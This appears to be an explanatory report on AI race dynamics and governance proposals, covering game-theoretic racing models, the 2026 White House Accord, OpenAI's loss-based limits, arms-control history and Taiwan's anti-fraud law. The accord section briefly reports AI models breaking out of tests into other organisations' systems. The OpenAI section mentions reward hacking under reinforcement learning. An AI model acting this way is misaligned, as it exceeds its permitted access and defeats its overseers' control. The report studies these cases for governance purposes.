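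Earlier agreements have had very different results. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 got rid of nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a race in battleships, but navies competed in cruisers instead, and the treaty collapsed after 14 years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme. The AI agreements that companies signed or proposed in late 2026 resemble the two arms treaties more than the Montreal Protocol, because outsiders cannot yet check most of what matters and a company that broke them would face little penalty.

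### Why careful teams take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

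A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know. Suppose there are two hostile teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and that team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.8.

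- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.75. A wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.
- If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level at half of it. A chooses 0.6 and wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.
- If both teams know both capabilities, A lowers its safety level to 0.4. At any higher level, B could overtake A by taking almost no precautions, and B would rather gamble than let A win. The chance of disaster is 60%.

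With n teams, the general formulas for the safety level are µ/(en) when nobody knows anything, c/(en − e + 1) when each team knows its own capability, and the leader's lead divided by e when everyone knows everything. None can exceed 1. Averaging over all possible capabilities, again with µ at 1.5, gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
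|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In these examples, less enmity and fewer teams both make a disaster less likely. Information about teams' strength can make one more likely, because a weak team that knows it is weak has good reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut its own precautions. In this model, it is therefore always safest for teams to know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. If they already know their own, knowing their rivals' too can be slightly safer, provided the teams are not very hostile to each other.

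This does not mean that an AI agreement should keep everything secret. The information in the model is about capability, but an inspector could confirm that a rival was taking precautions without revealing how close the rival was to winning. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can damage the trust an agreement needs.

### When rewards and penalties help

An agreement can also reward careful teams or penalise reckless ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines both approaches in a race that lasts many rounds. In each round a team either follows safety rules or ignores them and moves faster. A team that always ignores them may suffer a disaster at the end and lose everything it has gained.

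The table shows the payoffs when a reckless team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60% chance of disaster. It sets the prize from a race at the safe speed to 1 and leaves out running costs and the small income teams earn along the way.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful team gets | 0.5 | 0 |
| A reckless team gets | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two careful teams share the prize and get 0.5 each. A reckless team facing a careful one wins the whole prize sooner, which makes it worth 1.5, but has only a 40% chance of keeping it, so its expected payoff is 0.6. Each team does better by being reckless whatever its rival does, so both become reckless and end up with an expected 0.3 each.

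At this speed, private and shared interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, teams already have enough reason to be careful. Below it, the teams do better overall by taking the risk.

Han and colleagues then let careful teams give up some of their own speed to slow a reckless rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, or to help a careful one, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Penalties reduce recklessness in the middle range even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender. But when the risk is low, very effective penalties also stop teams from taking chances that would have turned out well. Rewards avoid that problem, but they help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is and penalties when it is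 clearly high.

In many other models, a team does well if it starts out careful and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. That strategy made no difference in this model, because by the time the team responds, it has already fallen behind, and the winner takes the prize. A promise to be careful as long as others are is therefore of little use unless a breach is detected quickly.

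Both models assume that the first to finish gains an enormous advantage, and neither uses data from a real race. AI companies have so far shared the market and can lose customers after an accident, so they may face less pressure than the models assume. States that expect a decisive military advantage may face pressure closer to what the models describe. In Han and colleagues' model, a disaster hurts only the team that causes it. If it hurt others too, fewer risks would be worth taking and the case for penalties would be stronger.

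### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), they promised that each company should monitor what its most advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Each should also make sure the models do not break into other computer systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check these controls. A committee of independent board members should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

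The promise about breaking into systems came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their test environment.

The accord originally contained no dates. The White House published a timetable on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

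| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to measure a company against. Since each company chooses and pays its own auditor, a strict auditor could lose the contract.

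The accord creates no legal duties, although it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

If the companies keep their promises, they will probably notice dangerous behaviour sooner. But the accord includes no promise to slow down, so it does little about the pressure that makes companies cut corners. Team Human, a new movement described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), goes much further and demands an international agreement to slow AI development.

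### OpenAI's shared limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI has proposed an agreement that would slow companies down. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI's essay leaves the important numbers open, but the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure progress a week earlier.

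Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes as a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely continuations. Developers often use its logarithm, called loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

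Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree on a level of loss, perhaps combined with other measurements, and no company would go below it until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a particular milestone. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who for this reason considers a limit on loss much better than one on computing power alone.

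Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss describes a model only as it is after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers later use reinforcement learning to reward the model for good results, and it can improve a lot without any change in that loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several older models, including scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

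| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable.

According to oaoage, companies could also manipulate the measure by changing how they organise training or format the test. For example, a company might save useful material for a later stage, so that the model still learned from it but the recorded loss stayed high. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves.

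Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results can learn to get the reward in ways its developers did not want.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Downloadable models with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). At that rate, an improvement that normally takes 12 months would take about 23 months (range 16 to 34). Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models. The delay could also be shorter, because companies would put more effort into the stages of training that the limit did not cover.

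Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief adds that Kaplan raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, while neither OpenAI essay mentions any outside check.

Sharing such data also has a drawback. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information of this kind makes hostile teams take more risks. It would be safer to give the figures to an independent body that told everyone only whether each company was within the limit.

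### The Montreal Protocol

Until the 1980s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out these chemicals almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

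A country that stayed out could have gained by making cheap CFCs for everyone else. The protocol prevented this by banning trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and later trade in some products containing them. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more trade. Poorer countries also got an extra ten years to comply and help from a fund to which richer countries have contributed more than $4 billion since 1991.

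Companies could replace CFCs at a reasonable cost. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, announced in 1988 that it would stop production, and it stood to profit from the substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It also estimated that the benefits to the country would have been well above the costs even if it had acted alone.

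Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level by about 2066. The treaty may not deserve all the credit. Economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts were close to what countries would have chosen on their own. Their argument is less convincing for the later phase-out in poorer countries, many of which relied on the treaty's fund.

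Cheating was also easier to detect because the banned chemicals can be measured in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell quickly. Even with this monitoring, illegal production had continued for several years.

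An AI agreement would be harder to make attractive than the Montreal Protocol was. A refrigerator works almost as well without CFCs, so people gave up very little. Companies and states want powerful AI for what it can do, and nobody offers a safe substitute with the same abilities. The benefits of restraint are also much less certain, because nobody has measured an AI harm equivalent to the ozone hole.

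### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval powers of 1922 were rivals, as the leading AI states are now. Britain, the United States and Japan were all planning large, expensive battleships after the First World War, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. At a conference in Washington, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries scrap 66 ships, some of them unfinished, totalling about 1.9 million tons. The final treaty kept most of his plan.

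Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The five countries agreed to stop building such ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and later extended the pause to 1936. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific.

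The treaty had no inspectors, but there was little need for them because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign diplomats and newspapers could watch. Britain, the United States and Japan started no new battleships until the treaty expired, except for two that it specifically allowed Britain to build.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, and navies soon began building many of them right up to that size. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then limited heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers secretly exceeded the size limit by more than a tenth, a violation much harder to detect from outside than an extra ship.

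Many Japanese officers resented the smaller fleet that the Washington Naval Treaty allowed their country, and they gained influence in the 1930s. At the end of 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. It faced no fine or trade penalty for leaving, although its departure also freed its rivals to build. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which at more than 60,000 tons was far above the treaty's limit of 35,000.

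A limit on loss could have the same weakness as the limit on battleships. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, just as navies turned to cruisers, and the loss figures would make them look more restrained than they were. But a treaty can be useful even if it doesn't last. The five powers saved a great deal of money, and an AI pause of similar length would give researchers far more time to make AI safe than they have now.

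### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and now has more than 180 members, including all the major powers. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

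The Soviet Union helped bring the Biological Weapons Convention into force in 1975. By then it had set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation that secretly worked on weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official who left for the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the weapons programme until 1992.

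President Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in 1969, but Alibek wrote that many of the Soviet scientists believed the United States still had a secret one. The United States had no way to prove it had given up its weapons, so doing so did little to reassure the Soviet Union.

Inspections would have been difficult because a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons, and even a small amount of weaponized bacteria can do enormous harm. Countries began negotiating inspection rules in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies.

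The convention did not stop the member with the largest programme, but it may still have done some good. It made biological weapons shameful, and many countries may have decided against them partly for that reason, though nobody can know how many.

AI models present some of the same problems. A company can copy a finished model onto a few storage drives, and can use the same computers to train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Companies also have valuable secrets to protect from inspectors.

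### How the AI proposals compare

| Agreement | What others can count | Who is inside | What cheating gains | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Production, trade and gases in the air | Every UN member | Profit from a cheap chemical | Possible loss of trade and funding |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships and, roughly, their size | The five main naval powers | A somewhat stronger ship | Rivals start building again |
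| Biological Weapons Convention | Very little | More than 180 states | A secret weapon | A complaint that a powerful state can block |
| White House Accord | Teams, auditors and committee meetings | Six American companies | Time and money | Embarrassment |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Loss, measured by each company | Nobody yet | Possibly a decisive lead | Not yet decided |

The duties in the accord that are easiest to check do the least to serve its purpose. Anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but a company could meet every deadline with an auditor who sees very little. The accord's membership is also too narrow to slow a race, because Amazon, Microsoft and all the Chinese developers are outside it.

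Governments could count computer chips more easily than they could measure what AI models can do. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips in data centres large enough to see from space. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A register could record who owns the chips, and inspectors could check what the largest data centres use them for. Chip counts would become less useful as developers learned to do more with each chip, so an agreement would also need to measure models' abilities directly.

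Control over chips could make joining an AI agreement worthwhile, as trade rules did for the Montreal Protocol, whose restrictions any country could escape by joining. Members could limit sales of advanced chips to countries that accepted inspections. The United States already restricts China's access to these chips, but China cannot regain access by agreeing to safety rules. Kilian explains China's response by arguing that it therefore has more reason to build its own chip industry than to cooperate.

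Penalties would also have to be large enough to deter cheating. If secretly breaking a limit would earn a company $10 billion, and inspectors had a 20% chance of finding out, the fine would need to exceed $50 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. With an 80% chance, it would need to exceed only $12.5 billion. Better inspection therefore allows smaller and more believable penalties. But if a company or state expected AI to give it lasting power over its rivals, a fine of any size might fail to deter it, so inspectors would have to catch the breach before it gained that power.

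### Would a pause let less careful rivals lead?

Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in February 2026 shows how hard it is for one developer to be careful alone. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In the revised policy, it no longer promised to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, those others would set the pace and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

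The new policy retains a narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic also promises regular public risk reports and lists measures that it wants the whole industry to adopt.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* that the change showed methods of assessing and limiting risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He welcomed the public reports but warned that, with no fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. The old promise mattered most when competitors were pressing ahead, because companies are then most tempted to cut corners. OpenAI similarly dropped its cap on investors' profits once it became inconvenient.

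Anthropic's argument depends on its rivals being less careful than it is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all the teams have the same attitude to risk, so disaster becomes less likely if one leaves. With five hostile teams that know nothing about one another, one team's departure reduces the chance of disaster from 70% to about 63%. If there are only two teams, one leaving removes the risk, because the other no longer has a reason to hurry.

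The result can change if some teams are more careful than others. If a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, its reckless rival has a 30% chance, and each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 20%. If the careful company pauses, the risk rises to 30%, unless the rival responds to the reduced pressure by taking more care. The pause lowers the overall risk only if the rival's risk falls below 20%. Nobody knows how real companies would respond, and with several strong competitors left, one company's pause might not reduce the pressure much.

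Another defence of staying in the race follows from the model. When all competitors know each other's capability, a leader with a larger lead has more room to be careful. This helps only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety. Anthropic's narrower promise would require that, but the company itself decides whether it is leading and whether the danger is significant. Every competitor can also claim to be the careful one that has to stay ahead, and outsiders have little way to test the claim.

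A short pause may be less damaging than the argument suggests. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most powerful models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". This shows that a leading company can stop for a while by itself, but not that it could sustain a pause for a year.

Companies can also promise to stop if their competitors do. Such a promise requires little of a company until others accept it, and it does not let a reckless rival take the lead. Britain and Japan scrapped their battleships together, though they probably would not have done so alone. The promise would have to name the competitors, the measurement that triggers the pause and the people who check it, since in Han and colleagues' model one round of undetected cheating is enough to lose the race. Anthropic's list of measures for the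 whole industry and OpenAI's shared limits are steps towards a joint promise, but neither company has yet named a level at which it would stop.

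## Public trust: Taiwan's citizen assembly and its law on scam advertisements

Distrust makes it harder for companies and states to slow an AI race, and governments struggle to warn or protect people who no longer believe what they see and hear. In March 2024, Taiwan's government held an afternoon-long online discussion with 447 people about how large platforms should deal with AI-generated falsehoods. That summer, Taiwan passed a law that requires platforms to check who pays for their advertisements and to remove scams within a day of being told about them. Two years later, reported monthly losses to online and telephone fraud had fallen by 71%. The law probably helped, but police and banks were also doing more. There is little evidence that the assembly changed the law or the losses.

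### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that more trust is a poor goal, because people should trust only those who deserve it. Suppose a government puts a "checked" badge on investment advertisements, but its checks miss half of the scams. A publicity campaign that persuades more people to rely on the badge would increase both trust and losses. The government would do better to improve the checks and then publish how many scams got through.

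Cheap synthetic media can cause the opposite problem, in which people stop trusting things that deserve it. If a viewer sees 100 video clips and cannot tell that two are fake, any one clip is 98% likely to be genuine. If AI adds 40 more convincing fakes, the likelihood falls to 70% (98 out of 140), although the genuine clips are as accurate as before. A sensible viewer might then doubt a real police warning.

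*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) found signs of this in an experiment with about 2,000 people in Britain. A fake video of Barack Obama left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. Dishonest people can also exploit the doubt by dismissing true reports as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) found that politicians could win back some support this way after a written report of a scandal, but not after a video. The experiments predate cheap, convincing fake video, so video may offer less protection now.

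### How the assembly worked

By 2024, fake investment advertisements, many using the faces of famous people, were a serious problem in Taiwan. 警政署's *劉世芳：內政部公布打詐儀錶板 提升全民防詐意識* (2024), a notice from the national police, traced 97.9% of that July's online investment fraud to advertisements on Meta's platforms. The fraudsters then usually moved their victims into group chats on the messaging app LINE. A scammer who fakes an endorsement is misusing AI, but the problem is also structural, because platforms earn money from the advertisements while others bear the losses.

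The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes how the government chose participants and what they did.

1. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers from its official 111 number and received 1,760 valid replies.
2. Organisers selected people from those who replied so that the group would match the population by sex, age and region. They also recruited some workers from the digital industry separately.
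3. Participants received a booklet with arguments for and against each proposal, which seven experts had reviewed.
4. On 23 March, 447 people joined 44 online groups of about ten. Software timed the speakers, managed the queue and encouraged quieter members to talk.
5. Each group chose two questions for a panel of experts. Participants answered the same survey before and after the event.

By the ministry's figures, the participants did not mirror the population in education or occupation, although Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, later said they did. About 88% had at least a college degree, compared with roughly half of Taiwanese adults, and 93% used a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for 54%. Fewer than 1% of the people who got the text message replied, and those who did were probably more interested in technology than most.

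### What the participants concluded

The participants strongly supported regulation, but most had done so before they arrived.

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Government should bear the main responsibility | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Substantial fines for platforms that misuse AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
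| Suspension of AI systems that break the standards | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms must disclose their algorithms | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Large majorities gave the main responsibility to both the platforms and the government, so the government could cite their support for almost any law. The most informative result is that support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell sharply. Participants may have learned about drawbacks, such as helping scammers evade detection, or the booklet and experts may have favoured the platforms. It is hard to know why support fell, because the ministry reports no control group that took both surveys without the discussion.

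Trust in the ministry rose by 9 percentage points to 68%, which the ministry presents as a success. The participants had enjoyed a well-run event and perhaps learned more about the ministry's work, but the afternoon did not make the ministry more competent or honest. Whether it deserved the extra trust depends on what it did next.

### From the assembly to the law

*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the four questions that participants in the assembly discussed: whether platforms should regulate themselves, and how they should use AI to analyse threats, help users and raise standards. None was specifically about advertising, although Tang has presented the assembly as the ministry's response to scam advertisements.

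In April the ministry discussed the results with international technology companies. The cabinet approved a draft anti-fraud law in May (Taipei Times, 2024), and the legislature passed it in July. The ministry says the assembly's views "correspond to" the draft, which is a weaker claim than saying they shaped it.

Some of the main ideas were also older than the assembly. A 2023 change to the securities law already covered fake investment advertisements. *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts* (Chung and Chung) describes fines of NT$120,000 (about US$4,000) for platforms that left these advertisements up for more than 24 hours after a police notice. The assembly may have made a broader law easier to pass by showing that the public would accept it. To show that the assembly also changed the law's content, the government would have to publish drafts from before and after the event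 and identify the clauses that changed.

The new law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, applies to Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. According to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a platform has to:

- verify who places and who pays for each advertisement, and display their identities
- make advertisers disclose any AI-generated likeness of a person
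- remove or block a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning about it or receiving an official notice
- suspend the advertiser's account and give its details to the police.

A platform that fails to act on a scam may have to compensate the victims jointly with the scammer, so ignoring the scam can cost it more than the advertisement earns. For example, a platform might earn NT$5,000 from an advertisement that costs a victim NT$1 million. If it ignores a police notice and has a 5% chance of having to cover the loss, its expected cost is NT$50,000, ten times what it earned.

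Takedowns alone had not worked well. Police asked platforms to remove more than 130,000 investment scam advertisements in the year to June 2024, but similar ones kept appearing, according to 警政署's *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告 國內知名人士重複遭冒用* (2024). Identity checks, which began in January 2025, make it harder for a banned advertiser to return under another name. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' rules provide for live video checks with random questions to catch people who use masks or recorded or simulated video (*網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容*), but a scammer can still pay someone else to pass the check.

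Fines have been modest. Meta's first fine, in May 2025, was NT$1 million for two advertisements. Its second was NT$15 million for 23 cases (TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025)), or about NT$650,000 each. The law allows fines of up to NT$10 million for an ordinary violation. For serious or persistent violations, the government can impose higher fines and restrict access to the platform.

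### Did fraud fall because of the law?

Reported fraud has clearly fallen. The case count for August 2024 comes from TVBS News (2025), and the November 2024 figures come from the Taipei Times (2024). The November 2025 figures come from TWSE, Taiwan's stock exchange, and the June 2026 figures from CNA's *刑事局深化警銀合作 偕遠東銀行跨域聯防阻詐* (2026). The August 2024 losses are calculated from the exchange's statement that losses had fallen 57% by November 2025.

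| Month | Reported cases | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 19,590 | About NT$13.9 billion |
| November 2024 | 18,204 | NT$12.6 billion |
| November 2025 | About 13,000 | NT$6.0 billion |
| June 2026 | Over 11,000 | About NT$4.7 billion |

The police began publishing this series only at the end of August 2024, after the law had taken effect, so it doesn't cover the period before the law, but it does cover a few months before the identity checks. Between December 2024 and March 2025, investment scams fell from 186 a day to 90, while other scams fell from 314 to 250, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025). If investment scams had fallen at the same rate as other scams, they would have dropped to about 148 a day. The checks might account for the difference of 58 a day.

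But the fall may have come too soon for the identity checks to have caused it. Premier Cho Jung-tai told legislators in August 2025 that nearly 95% of victims do not realise they have been cheated until six months later, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. If so, most people who reported a scam in March had fallen for it before the checks began.

The figures by type of fraud also suggest that other measures mattered. *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅* (魯, 2026) reports the cabinet's comparison of the latest monthly figures with those for August 2024. Losses from fake investments had fallen by 89%, but losses from fake buyers who cheat online sellers had fallen almost as much, by 84%, and those scammers can contact their victims without buying an advertisement. Losses from fake shopping pages and online posts had risen by 733%, perhaps partly because some scammers had switched methods.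 These losses still made up only about 9% of the daily total, so most of the overall fall was not a shift from one kind of fraud to another.

Police broke up more than 2,000 fraud rings in the first seven months of 2025. Banks also stopped suspicious payments, but this alone explains little of the fall in losses. They blocked about NT$10.2 billion in 2024 and NT$10.4 billion in the first 11 months of 2025, according to the National Immigration Agency. The monthly average rose by only about NT$0.1 billion, while monthly losses fell by almost NT$8 billion between August 2024 and November 2025. The safest reading is that of *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* (2026), which credits the improvement to the government's whole anti-fraud programme.

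Counts of advertisements are even harder to interpret, since a rise could mean that there were more scams or that companies got better at finding them. 陳 (2025) reports that a monitoring scheme run by the financial regulator with Meta and Google found 4,274 scam advertisements a month in 2024 and 4,666 a month in the first five months of 2025. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements from March 2024 to mid-July 2026.

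In the latest figures from Taichung, scam losses from January to October 2026 were 44% lower than a year earlier, but fake investment cases had recently begun to increase again (許, 2026, *中市警局大力度打詐作為 件數及財損降幅六都掄元*).

None of these figures measures trust or the number of scams that used AI. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-assisted fraud is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common it is. Taiwan could have learned more by introducing the identity checks on one platform a few months before the others and comparing the advertisements that victims reported from each platform.

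### Labels can mislead too

A weakness of the law's rule on AI-generated likenesses is that honest companies will label them but scammers will not. If people come to expect labels on fakes, an unlabelled fake may look more convincing.

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting fact-checking labels on some false headlines made people more willing to share the unlabelled ones. Without any labels, people were willing to share about 30% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share only 16% of those, but 36% of the false headlines without one. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked true headlines as true, because people then had less reason to assume that an unlabelled story had passed a check.

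Labels can also make people doubt true information. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or written by humans. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. Many people assumed AI had done all the work without supervision. A label that explained what AI had done might mislead them less.

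These studies used news headlines, not advertisements, and people may behave differently when their own money is at stake. Still, their results support Taiwan's identity checks more than its AI labels. Identity checks apply to all advertisers, honest or not, and help the police find the person behind an advertisement. An AI label shows how an advertiser made a picture, but not whether the offer is genuine.

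### What discussion changes

Better evidence on deliberation comes from *America in One Room*, an experiment held near Dallas in 2019. More than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other divisive issues in small groups with moderators and experts, while a control group only answered surveys. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) found that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from about two-thirds to one-third. Supporters of each party also felt warmer towards supporters of the other.

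A year after the weekend, participants were still more politically engaged than the control group, and they voted differently in the 2020 election. But they had agreed to give up several days to talk politics with strangers, so others might react differently. Taiwan's event was also much shorter, so participants had less time to change their minds.

Such weekends are expensive, which is one reason people are interested in AI mediators. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested one, called the Habermas Machine, with more than 5,000 people in Britain.

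1. About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system selects the one that would win a vote.
4. The participants criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. The revised statements gave weight to minority objections instead of just repeating the majority's view. A virtual assembly with a more representative sample of 200 people from Britain produced similar results.

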